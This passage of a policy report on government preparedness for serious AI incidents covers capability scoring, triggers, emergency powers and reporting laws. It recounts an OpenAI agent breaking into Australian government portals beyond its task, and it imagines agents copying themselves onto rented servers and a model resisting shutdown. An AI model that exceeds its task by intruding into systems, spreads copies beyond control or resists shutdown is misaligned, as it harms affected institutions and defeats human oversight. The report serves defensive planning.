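| Bring departments together within an hour | E2, X1: counts | E2, X1: counts | E2, X1: counts | E2, X1: counts | 4 |
| Order a data centre to stop a workload | E3, X2: counts | Not applicable | E3, X3: fails | E2, X2: counts | 2 |
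| Make vaccines at emergency speed | Not applicable | E3, X1: counts | Not applicable | Not applicable | 1 |
| Cut the country's foreign internet links | E2, X3: fails | Not applicable | E2, X3: fails | Not applicable | 0 |

Bringing departments together ranks highest because every crisis requires it. Stopping a workload fails in the power-grid example because the grid's control software runs in the same data centre.

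A stricter rule counts only decisive capabilities, those with E = 3 and X no higher than 2. Under this rule, the meeting's score drops from 4 to 0, while the data-centre order and the vaccines score 1 each. A government that followed only the no-regret rule could therefore be well prepared to hold meetings but have no means of stopping a threat.

The name "no-regret" is also too strong for this formula. The data-centre order keeps its score of 2 even though using it in the power-grid case would do severe harm, because the rule doesn't subtract failures. The formula leaves out price too, so a capability whose only side effect is its cost to the state gets the best score for externalities, whether it costs £1 million or £1 billion.

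### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues did the rating themselves and had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. They present the ratings as illustrations and say they are not strongly committed to them.

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under almost every rule. This is encouraging because a government could start on both before deciding how much risk to accept. But the result may partly reflect the wording, since "mobilise institutions" is broad enough to help in nearly any emergency, while narrower capabilities have fewer chances to score. When the team counted only decisive capabilities, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, and cutting off deployed AI systems ranked first with 32%.

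The pilot also measured how far the capabilities needed in the scenarios exceeded what a competent government could improvise. The gap was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biology and 36% for cyberattacks. These differences are plausible, since health ministries and cyber agencies already handle outbreaks and hacks, while hardly any official has had to shut down an AI system against its developer's expectations.

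In the most demanding loss-of-control scenario, 12 of the 13 rated capabilities were indispensable. If each of the 12 were 90% likely to work when needed, and failures were independent, the chance that all 12 worked would be only 28%. At 95% each, it would be 54%. A government might therefore gain more from making its weakest capability reliable than from perfecting its best one. Twelve is the maximum, however, and scenarios within the same class differed about as much as the classes did from each other.

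In one scenario, where an actor wins the race to AGI, none of the capabilities was rated indispensable. Either the list lacks the right capability, or an emergency response is the wrong way to handle that problem, which would need action years earlier.

The main obstacle to rating every capability against every scenario is experts' time. With 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios, each expert would have to rate 1,820 pairs. At ten minutes a pair, that would take about 300 hours, or roughly two months of full-time work. This was too much for a small team, but a government could easily afford ten such raters. The team also tried using AI models as raters, and it wants their ratings checked against those of human experts before anyone relies on them.

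Even a complete set of ratings would show only what a government needs. Someone would still have to find out what the government already has. The method also deliberately does not specify when to act.

### What the plan has to contain

The plan should name one office to take charge of an AI incident by default and set out when it hands over. Britain gives each type of emergency to the department that handles the subject in normal times. That works for floods, but in an AI incident officials may not know for days whether they face criminals, a foreign state or a laboratory's mistake, and each would fall to a different department. A committee of the UK Parliament has found "a distinct lack of clarity" about which departments are responsible for which aspects of national security, and AI would make this worse.

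Someone in government needs the legal authority to make a data centre suspend a particular workload and keep the records, without interrupting other customers. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments work out the procedures for this in advance with data-centre operators and AI companies. Operators will also want to know who pays if an order is mistaken.

Keeping one technical specialist on duty at all hours takes nearly five people working 35-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and illness. Few governments can match AI laboratories' pay for that many specialists, so the plan could include contracts with outside experts who already have security clearance. Britain has trained more than 4,500 civil servants in crisis management since 2023, according to the Cabinet Office, but crisis managers would still need specialists to interpret an AI agent's logs.

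**Secure communications.** A warning has to reach the person who can act on it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) studies how the US government might run its own AGI programme. It takes as a model the system American agencies have used for urgent intelligence since 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time for critical reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour. The paper also recommends a protected channel for technical staff who disagree with their managers, since these staff will usually be the first to see a problem.

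**Continuity of government.** Ministers must be able to govern even if they can't trust their own networks. An AI agent inside a government system might read the response plan, and a convincing imitation of a minister's voice could be used to give false orders. Some remedies are old-fashioned, such as printed instructions, agreed code words and a room where people can meet. Britain is already reviving its "War Books", the step-by-step instructions for war that departments kept during the Cold War.

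**Measures for job losses and economic shock.** In March 2020 the British government announced that it would pay most of the wages of employees who had no work because of the pandemic. It took the first claims a month later, which was possible because employers already reported wages to the tax office every payday. A government without such records would need to build them before a shock. The British scheme preserved jobs that people expected to return to. If AI had permanently replaced a team of accountants, paying their employer to keep them would only delay the layoffs, so the plan would need direct support for workers and a way to replace lost income tax.

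### Choosing triggers

A trigger is an observable event or measurement that officials agree in advance will set off a specific action. This saves them from arguing about whether a danger is real enough to act on while it grows. The examples below are invented.

| Sign | Action | Who acts | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does over half of a frontier company's research with only high-level supervision | Weekly reports to government | AI security institute | Two quarters below the level |
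| Agents run for an hour on computers their developer can't reach | Duty team meets and hosts preserve records | Cyber agency | Investigators account for every copy |
| Two institutes find that a model resists shutdown in tests | Minister decides within a day whether to pause its use | Lead minister | The model passes both sets of tests |
| New unemployment claims in one industry double within three months | Emergency payments begin | Finance ministry | Claims fall for six months |

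The first row depends on figures that companies can currently choose not to publish. Chan and colleagues want governments to require standard reports on how much research AI does and how fast algorithms improve, because much of the evidence of an intelligence explosion would exist only inside companies.

A trigger also has to come early enough. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a substantial buffer between the capability that staff must report and the one that stops development. If a capability keeps doubling at a steady rate, a planner can calculate the size of the buffer:

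*trigger level = danger level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)*

Suppose a government wants to be ready before AI can complete 167-hour tasks, the working month used earlier. It needs six months to prepare, and testers measure the models every three months, so the lead time may be as long as nine months. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, the government has to start preparing when AI reaches 35-hour tasks. That trigger falls to 20 hours if the length doubles every 89 days, the fastest trend, and rises to 68 hours if it doubles every seven months, the slowest. All three triggers are beyond the 16 hours that METR's tasks can reliably measure, so the government would first have to pay for tests with longer tasks.

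Reporting on fixed dates is another weak point, because AI progress could speed up between reports. Hastings-Woodhouse would have staff report at regular intervals, whenever a listed capability appears, and whenever effective compute (the computing power used for training, adjusted for better algorithms) grows by a set factor. In 2025, by her account, OpenAI's threshold for new tests was a doubling, Anthropic's a factor of four and Google DeepMind's a factor of six. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* put growth in effective compute at more than tenfold a year. At exactly tenfold, a company would test about every 4, 7 or 9 months under these rules. If that growth became ten times as fast, the intervals would shrink to about 11, 22 and 28 days, and at least three tests would come due between quarterly reports.

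False alarms limit how sensitive a trigger can be. If a monthly test has a 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is about 21%. Requiring two independent tests to agree would cut that yearly chance to about 0.5%, but if each test catches 90% of real dangers, the pair would catch only 81%. A government could reasonably take minor, reversible actions, such as preserving records, after one alarm, but might want two before it shuts down a service that millions of people use.

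Mengesha and colleagues point out that disagreement over a threshold, or over whether someone has crossed it, can block action. A plan can reduce this problem by naming the person who makes the finding and letting them act on it even if others dissent.

### Britain, China and the United States

Britain has most of the parts of a national contingency plan but has not combined them. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June 2026, sets out five possible futures and states that it is not government policy. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) reports that they range from slow progress with less disruption than expected to a take-off. The National Capabilities Assessment tests 23 government response capabilities against worst-case scenarios, and in 2026 a dedicated team challenged its findings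 for the first time. Mengesha and colleagues consider the assessment the only current British route to preparing for a sudden AI crisis. By their initial count, each of their own scenarios could occur in at least two of the five futures in *AI Scenarios 2030*.

Nobody appears to be responsible for connecting the scenarios to the capabilities. In March 2026 the technology minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the government was preparing for the possibility of "very rapid progress" in AI. When asked which mechanisms coordinate preparations for loss of control, he described research at the AI Security Institute and a fund of up to £27 million for alignment work, according to Parallel Parliament, but did not name a coordinating body. One may exist in secret, but departments that don't know about it can't include it in their exercises.

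China has gone further in placing AI within its ordinary emergency system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later, Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. Chinese law divides the handling of every emergency into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. In September 2025, a standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI and set out ten types of incident and four levels of severity.

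This gives Chinese officials a familiar routine and a common vocabulary, but much of the detail concerns harmful content and ordinary security failures. The severity levels also classify an incident after it has happened, whereas a trigger based on a model's capabilities might prompt precautions beforehand. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators require frontier developers to commit in advance to safety measures at specified capability thresholds. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI already has "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that can stop a release.

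Zhang and colleagues note that the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. California's law, in force since January 2026, and New York's, which applies from January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. The federal AI Action Plan of July 2025, cited by Mengesha and colleagues, proposed adding AI to existing plans for responding to cyber incidents. Those plans have clear lead agencies. Under a 2016 presidential directive, the Justice Department led investigations of major cyberattacks and the Department of Homeland Security led assistance to victims. That division would suit an incident in which AI agents break into a power company better than one in which a laboratory's model corrupts its own successor.

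The President might be able to do a great deal with the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Hastings-Woodhouse finds that a literal reading could allow the government to control the supply of computing power, but that experts dispute whether this would work in practice. It would be better to settle this before an emergency. As late as October 2025, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, were still arguing for a plan to respond to loss of control and offering an outline for one.

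### Testing the plan with exercises

Chan and colleagues recommend war games that simulate an intelligence explosion, and several already exist. In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, players take the roles of the President's senior advisers and meet after a crisis has begun. In one scenario, they must respond to destructive cyberattacks before they know who or what is behind them. In March 2026, RAND published lessons from another scenario, about a surprise in cyber capabilities. Exercises like these are good at exposing orders that nobody has the authority to give.

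Intelligence Rising covers a longer period. Its players run governments and AI companies over several simulated years and decide how much to spend on capabilities and safety. In 2024 its organisers reported that, across 43 games over four years, races between the players tended to destabilise the simulated world, and cooperation between countries was important for avoiding catastrophe.

The 43 games of Intelligence Rising don't show whether real governments would race, or how often a race would end badly. The designers decided what AI could do on each turn and how dangerous it was, so the same assumptions influenced every game. Players also know that nobody will die and that the game will end that day. Another 200 games under the same rules would provide more evidence about how people play, but not about the probability of a real disaster.

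Drills of a single capability can produce real measurements. For example, a government could ask a data centre, without warning, to find and stop a harmless test program, and time the response. At 95% confidence, ten successes in a row would still be compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%, and thirty with a rate of about 10%. A failed drill is more useful, because it can reveal a problem that staff can fix the same day, such as a wrong phone number.

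Britain's Exercise Cygnus shows how easily a government can fail to act on the lessons of an exercise. Over three days in October 2016, more than 950 people rehearsed an influenza pandemic. The report, which the government did not publish until October 2020, concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic and listed 22 detailed lessons. The public inquiry into COVID-19 heard in 2023 that the government had completed work on only eight of them by the time the virus arrived, partly because it had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

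Acting on all 22 lessons would have helped, but Cygnus was based on the same assumption as the influenza plan. A smaller exercise that February, Alice, had simulated a coronavirus outbreak and raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing. That rehearsal was useful, but it had little influence on the national plan.

Britain's latest exercise, Pegasus, was the largest pandemic rehearsal in its history, and the Cabinet Office expects to publish a report on it this winter. The Cabinet Office has also promised independent panels to examine the government's preparations for the most severe crises. For AI exercises, a simple safeguard would be to give every finding an owner and a deadline, and to have someone outside the responsible department report each year on which findings remain open.

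### The case against planning for extremes

Money spent preparing for unlikely disasters can't be spent on hospitals and schools. Before 2014 Britain spent about £424 million stockpiling the influenza drug Tamiflu, and critics questioned how much good it would do even in an influenza pandemic. Governments could also spend heavily on AI preparations of doubtful value, especially if companies sold them expensive tools designed for outdated models. Officials who try to prepare for every possible disaster may also fail to prepare well for any specific one.

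The no-regret approach answers part of this objection, because duty teams, contact lists and clear legal powers cost little and help in many crises. But it doesn't show how much to spend on the expensive items. Suppose a specialist unit costs £20 million a year and would reduce the damage from an AI disaster by a tenth. If the disaster would cost £10 billion, the unit is worth its price when the chance of such a disaster is above 2% a year. For a £100 billion disaster, the threshold falls to 0.2%. A finance minister therefore still needs at least a rough estimate of the likelihood, and Mengesha and colleagues accept that their method ranks priorities but doesn't set a budget.

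A more serious worry is emergency rule, because a plan that lists powers to shut down computers and control communications may tempt a government to use them against critics or rivals. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow down research at every company except its favourite. Planners can reply that ministers without a plan will improvise in a crisis, and that ministers who do so tend to ask for broad powers and get them with little debate. A parliament that writes the law before a crisis can limit each power to a named danger, give it an end date and let affected companies challenge its use in court.

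That reply holds only if the government wants to keep to the limits. Similarly, the pilot's ratings are based on what a government acting in good faith would do. In some concentration-of-power scenarios, the danger would come from officials themselves, and a stronger executive would increase it. Planners should place some capabilities outside the executive. For example, an independent inspector could keep copies of the shutdown orders, and a parliamentary committee could have its own technical staff and the right to question a laboratory without a minister's permission.

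## The first days of a serious AI incident

The response to a serious AI incident starts when somebody notices that something is wrong. A government then has to confirm the problem, tell the right people, decide what to do, contain the AI system, inform the public and repair the damage. These stages overlap, and officials who treat them as a strict sequence lose time, for example by waiting to confirm every detail before telling a minister.

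| Stage | Who acts | What they need to know | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The developer, a hosting company or the victim | Which system is responsible and whether it is still running | Nobody is watching, or the alert looks routine |
| Confirmation | The cyber agency and AI specialists | What separate sets of records show | Staff wait for certainty |
| Notification | The developer, then each office up to the head of government | Whom to call | The message reaches the wrong inbox |
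| Decision | A minister or the head of government | The legal powers available and the cost of each mistake | Nobody in the room has the power to act |
| Containment | Hosting companies and the developer | Where every copy is and who else uses those machines | They miss a copy or destroy evidence |
| Public statement | A minister or the head of government | Which facts are firm and what people should do | Early reassurance that later facts contradict |
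| Recovery | The organisations affected and outside investigators | How the system got in and what would show that it has gone | Services restart before anyone has fixed the cause |

To find a government's weak points quickly, Mengesha and colleagues suggest that officials imagine an unreleased model has copied itself onto rented cloud computers today. The officials then ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult, and what legal powers it would need.

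### Noticing and confirming

The developer is the most likely to notice an incident, and is often the only one who can. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found that detection depends on developers testing models before release and monitoring them afterwards, with few independent checks. Incidents involving open models are harder to detect because users can change the models and run them without monitoring. The study recommends that governments track computing resources and protect AI company employees who report problems.

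American officials would have little information with which to check a developer's report. According to The Future Society, a policy organisation, no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) examines the federal government's readiness for three scenarios: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a model, and users get round a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. No single office could count on hearing about all three, because the news would probably come from different organisations. A laboratory might report the escape, a counter-intelligence service the theft, and a health agency the first sign of the weapon.

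Loss of control is harder to confirm when officials don't agree on what the term means. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that it now appears in California law, a US Senate bill, the EU's code of practice and several companies' policies, though people still define it differently. Somani and colleagues use it for cases in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous AI, with potentially catastrophic results. The July attack on Hugging Face might meet that definition, but it didn't meet the stricter one used here.

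A severity scale can help, but some incidents fit more than one level. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* puts isolated incidents at level 2 and consistent patterns across several uses at level 3. Level 4 includes measurable harm and evidence that a system is hiding its aims, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work. A single agent that breaks into one government website could be at level 2 because the incident is isolated, or at level 4 because it did some harm. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, so two competent officials could disagree about whether to alert a minister.

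*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. For the second kind, it recommends investing beforehand in resilience that limits what an AI system can attack. Nobody will know on the first day which kind of incident it is, so it makes sense to act as if control can be regained. If it can't, trying to contain the system loses relatively little.

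### The Medicare breach

The best-documented case of a government learning about an AI incident is Australia's, and it went badly at almost every stage before containment.

On 18 June 2026 in California (19 June in Canberra), an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the safeguards of its public products, to research medical spending. Before the breach, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI told the government 83 days after the breach.

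OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. The company told ITPro that it spent the following weeks "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, 2026). Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met Altman in early September, about a week before the government heard about the breach, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

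At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency behind the portal, at an inbox the agency keeps for the public to report security flaws. The email described how the agent got in and offered a briefing. Nobody at the agency read it until the daily check of the inbox the next afternoon. After the weekend, the agency's testers confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the agency took the portal offline at 6 p.m. that day.

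Staff rated the incident "low" in impact. A briefing for the minister on 18 September added that it had no regulatory implications. The Prime Minister's office heard about it the next day, nine days after the email. That afternoon a ministerial adviser asked whether anyone had told the country's AI Safety Institute. Nobody had, and the adviser suggested telling the institute on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

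| Interval | Length | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's own record of it | Up to 54 days | Better monitoring of agents |
| OpenAI's record to its email | At least 29 days | A reporting deadline |
| Email to taking the portal offline | 5 days and 15 hours | A staffed contact point |
| Email to the Prime Minister's office | 9 days | A rule on when to tell ministers |

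OpenAI and Services Australia both made the mistake of treating the incident as mainly technical. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later explained in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* that staff had seen it that way and wanted to deal with technical counterparts. Services Australia checked and fixed the software flaw competently, but the more important news was that an AI agent had broken into a government system without anyone asking it to. That mattered to officials who had never heard of the portal.

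The "low" rating was defensible if impact means harm done. The portal held grouped statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or kept access. If the rating had also covered the cause of the incident and whether the same thing could happen to a more sensitive system, the email would probably have reached the AI Safety Institute sooner.

### The announcement and the inquiry

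Officials had worried that OpenAI would publish first. Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time, from New York. The government had to reassure people that their records were safe while explaining that it took the matter seriously. Marles called the impact "relatively minor" and said that the agent's contacts with three other websites appeared normal, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Twelve days later OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites. Marles had qualified his claim with "relatively", but a minister in his position would do better to say how much checking remains.

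Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the investigation would also look at why government systems had failed to detect the breach. On 6 October Kwon appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney, which Altman had declined to attend. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. He said that OpenAI had waited because it wanted more facts, and that it had learned "that it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

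OpenAI now notifies affected parties immediately and is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The review costs more than $500,000 a day, and the company has informed over 100 organisations worldwide. It also monitors training in real time, and Kwon said this allowed it to warn the New South Wales government of another intrusion within 48 hours. If he is right, faster detection helped more than the new notification policy, since OpenAI could not have reported within two days an intrusion that it took eight weeks to find.

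### What Australia plans to require

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, though it did not release the review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the main ones. The review recommended that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including "misaligned behaviour", and explore legal protection for developers that disclose incidents and near misses.

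Albanese also announced an AI safety regulator that would be able to penalise companies that fail to notify the government rapidly or refuse independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government plans to introduce a bill for these measures in 2027, and for now companies decide whether to notify it, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a duty to report.

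The review also suggested making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm that its model then causes. Existing law seems poorly suited to such cases. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) says it is unclear whether the Medicare breach broke any law, while Head Topics says it did not. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

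The proposed offence could discourage the reporting that the proposed protection is meant to encourage. A company that fears prosecution has a reason to keep quiet about a breach that only it knows of, which was OpenAI's position that August. Head Topics expects some relief from penalties for companies that report in time. This relief will encourage reporting only if it is certain enough for a company's lawyers to rely on it on the first day.

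### Reporting duties elsewhere

Most data breach laws require the organisation that lost the data to report the breach. They don't help when that organisation doesn't know about it, or when no personal data are involved. The newer AI laws require the developer to report instead. The table's deadlines of two and five days, 24 hours and 72 hours come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Deadline | Who receives the report |
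|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force for the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice | A voluntary way to comply with the Act | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The same |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's emergency services office, or a suitable public safety authority in the 24-hour cases |
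| New York's RAISE Act | Applies from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | State authorities |
| Australia | No duty specific to AI | None yet | Not yet settled |

The code also states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but Zhang and colleagues write that generally only Congress can override those laws.

If these rules had covered the Medicare breach and the clock had started on 12 August, the deadline would have been 15 August under New York's rule, 17 August under the EU code and 27 August under California's rule. OpenAI's email of 10 September would have missed all three. But each clock starts only once the developer knows, or has good reason to believe, that something has happened, so even a 24-hour rule would have produced a warning 55 days after the breach.

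The breach might not have qualified anyway. California's list of reportable incidents mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic harm. It includes a model deceiving its developer, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and breaching a statistics portal falls far short of that. High thresholds spare officials many trivial reports, but they also exclude near misses that could have served as warnings. Australia's more ambitious review calls for near misses to be reported too.

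A Californian report would also have gone to Sacramento, not Canberra, and whether it travelled any further would have depended on arrangements between governments.

### Who can stop a program on somebody else's computer

The Future Society summarizes the American position as "reporting is not response". Once officials know where an agent is running, somebody has to be able to stop it, and the machine it runs on usually belongs to a private company.

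The hosting company can generally act fastest. Amazon's standard cloud contract lets it suspend a customer immediately if the customer's use poses a security risk to the service or to anyone else, and other large providers have similar terms. An official needs a contact at the provider and a convincing account of the facts. But the contract doesn't require the provider to act, and the provider will want evidence because it may lose business or face a legal claim if it cuts off an innocent customer. Large customers may also have negotiated terms that make suspension harder, and cloud contracts don't cover computers that a laboratory owns.

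In the **United Kingdom**, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make emergency regulations that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do, including ordering a data centre to suspend a workload. The monarch normally makes these regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting for the monarch would cause serious delay.

Ministers can make emergency regulations only if an emergency is happening or about to happen and it threatens serious damage to human welfare, to the environment, or to security through war or terrorism. Damage to human welfare includes disrupted supplies of money, food, water or energy, and disrupted communications, transport or health services. The need must be urgent, existing law must be too slow or too weak, and the measure must be proportionate. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses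 of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. The regulations can't override the Human Rights Act or create an offence punishable by more than three months in prison.

An agent would probably meet these conditions once it had taken over a hospital's computers, but probably not while it was still running quietly on 12 rented servers, when stopping it would be easiest. The power is also unfamiliar. Ministers did not use it even for COVID-19, when they relied on public health law and a new Act.

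**The United States** has many emergency powers, but none written for a serious AI incident. Declaring a national emergency only lets the President use powers in other laws, each with its own conditions. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President block dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest, but only if the threat comes wholly or largely from abroad. It might help against a foreign company renting servers to runaway agents, but it fits poorly if a Californian laboratory's agents are running on computers in California.

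The Defense Production Act lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence and require companies to put government orders first. Its purpose is to get things made, but a lawyer could argue that allocating a data centre's capacity to the government would push all other work off the machines. As noted earlier, experts dispute how far the Act reaches, and most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them. A President who acts without clear legal authority risks being overruled in court. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to seize them.

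A court warrant may be more useful than any of these laws, because prosecutors can get one within hours and it limits what the government may do. In April 2021 the FBI used a warrant to remove malicious code from hundreds of privately owned computers in the United States, many of whose owners did not know the code was there. But a warrant depends on evidence of a crime, and a judge might doubt that a crime had occurred if no person meant the AI agents to break in.

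### Seventy-two hours at a fictional laboratory

Marlpit is an imaginary AI laboratory in Manchester. At 6 a.m. on a Monday it tells the AI Security Institute that some of its agents may be running on computers it doesn't control. It can name one British hosting company, Brackwell.

At each decision, officials can compare the cost of a false alarm with the cost of waiting a few hours for better evidence. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is real, *C* the cost of acting, and *W* the extra damage if the alarm is real and they wait. Waiting is cheaper on average only if

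*p × W < (1 − p) × C*

*C* counts only when the alarm is false, because if the alarm is real the government will have to incur *C* eventually. The rule for the Corvane brief was different because it compared acting with never acting. All the figures in the table are invented, and *p* refers to the machines or model that each decision concerns.

| Hour | Decision | Legal basis | *p* | *C* | *W* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
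| 2 | The Institute asks Marlpit and Brackwell to keep all records | Consent | 30% | £50,000 | £2 million |
| 6 | The cyber agency asks Brackwell to suspend 12 accounts | Brackwell's contract with its customers | 60% | £200,000 | £5 million |
| 14 | Ministers consider pressing a second host, Ostrey, to stop machines that also run a payroll service | Ostrey's consent, as nothing compels it | 40% | £6 million | £3 million |
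| 27 | A senior minister orders four data centres to suspend named workloads | Civil Contingencies Act | 90% | £40 million | £30 million |
| 72 | The minister keeps Marlpit's model switched off for another week | The same regulations, if Parliament approves them | 20% | £7 million | £60 million |

The decisions at hours 2 and 6 are easy. At hour 2, keeping records costs almost nothing, and without them investigators may never find out what happened. At hour 6, the average cost of waiting is £3 million (60% of £5 million), compared with £80,000 for acting on a false alarm.

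At hour 14, by contrast, the estimate favours waiting. Ostrey's logs are ambiguous, and 90,000 people are due their wages that night. Waiting six hours for a proper search costs £1.2 million on average, while stopping the machines at once risks £3.6 million. No essential service has failed, so the government's lawyers doubt that the emergency test is met. They point out that the Act also covers an emergency that is about to happen, but nobody can say what this one would be, and ministers wait.

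By hour 20, the search shows that the agents had been on Ostrey's machines and moved to other hosts at hour 17. At hour 26, a group of hospitals loses its booking system.

The ministers' arithmetic was correct, but their £3 million estimate of the cost of waiting was poor because it assumed that stopping the agents would work just as well six hours later. Under the rule, an estimate above £9 million would have meant acting, though they would still have needed Ostrey to agree, perhaps in return for a promise to cover its losses. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. In a suspected loss of control, *W* should therefore include the chance that the system becomes much harder to stop, even if that makes the estimate rough.

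The booking system failure also gives ministers grounds to use the Act, because disruption to health services is one of the harms it names and existing law offers no quick way to compel four companies. At hour 27, a senior minister signs regulations that require the data centres to suspend the named workloads and keep the evidence. The regulations also set out who will compensate innocent customers, because the order will cost £40 million even if an ordinary software fault turns out to have caused the hospital disruption. They have no force in Ireland, where there is a fifth data centre, so the Prime Minister has to telephone the Irish government.

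At hour 30 the Prime Minister speaks in public. A false alarm would reduce public trust somewhat and might frighten a few patients into staying at home, but if she said nothing, people would learn from social media that their appointments had vanished. She says which hospitals have a problem, tells patients to attend emergency departments as usual, and confirms that investigators have found Marlpit's agents on outside computers. She does not say that the danger is over or that the agents caused the hospital failure, because nobody has established either. She promises another statement at 6 p.m.

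By hour 72 the data centres have suspended every known copy. Investigators still see a 20% chance that Marlpit has not fixed the cause or that another copy remains. Keeping the model off costs Marlpit £7 million if the worry is groundless, which averages £5.6 million given the 80% chance that it is. Restarting too soon would cost £12 million on average. Marlpit will object to keeping the model off, and it may be right. Investigators cannot yet tell whether this was a loss of control. It will have been one, starting on Monday, if another copy turns up in a month on a computer nobody can reach.

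### Getting back to normal

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), another RAND paper, argues that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life. If so, recovery means more than restoring the old system. Australia decided to move the portal's data to a newer, better-protected government platform because the portal was old and had known limits. This was easy because the portal held statistics. A hospital can't retire its booking system in a week, so it may have to bring the system back online with a weakness it understands and assign more people to monitor it.

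Responders also need to act quickly. According to Head Topics, Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly found flaw but now take about ten hours with AI. After OpenAI told Services Australia exactly how the agent, which was only looking for statistics, had entered a portal in June, the agency needed 135 hours to close it.

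## Warning and coordination between governments

When OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach, Australian officials had little reason to suspect an American attack. If the AI agent had broken into a Chinese ministry, Chinese officials would first have asked whether the US government had sent it.

A sudden advance in AI is hard to interpret from abroad. When a laboratory holds back a model, foreign governments see only that nothing has been released. They cannot easily tell whether the laboratory considers the model unsafe or is keeping it for military use. The distinction matters because a safety problem would warrant their help, while military use may look like a bid for dominance.

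### How an accident becomes a crisis

The following case is invented, but the agents behave much as OpenAI's did in July.

1. On Monday, agents that an American laboratory is testing get onto the internet, rent servers in Singapore and break into a company that supplies control software to China's electricity grid. The laboratory doesn't notice.
2. On Tuesday, Chinese analysts find hundreds of coordinated intruders using unknown software flaws. Until recently, only a state could have managed that.
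3. On Wednesday, Beijing asks Washington for an explanation. American officials check with their own cyber forces and truthfully deny any operation.
4. Chinese leaders learn little from the denial, because Washington would deny a real attack too. As a precaution, Chinese hackers get into position inside American power companies.
5. On Friday, US agencies discover them. The Americans know that they haven't attacked China, so they conclude that China is preparing to attack them.
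6. The following Monday, the laboratory matches its logs to the intrusion and tells the White House. Washington passes on the true explanation, which by now sounds like a cover story.

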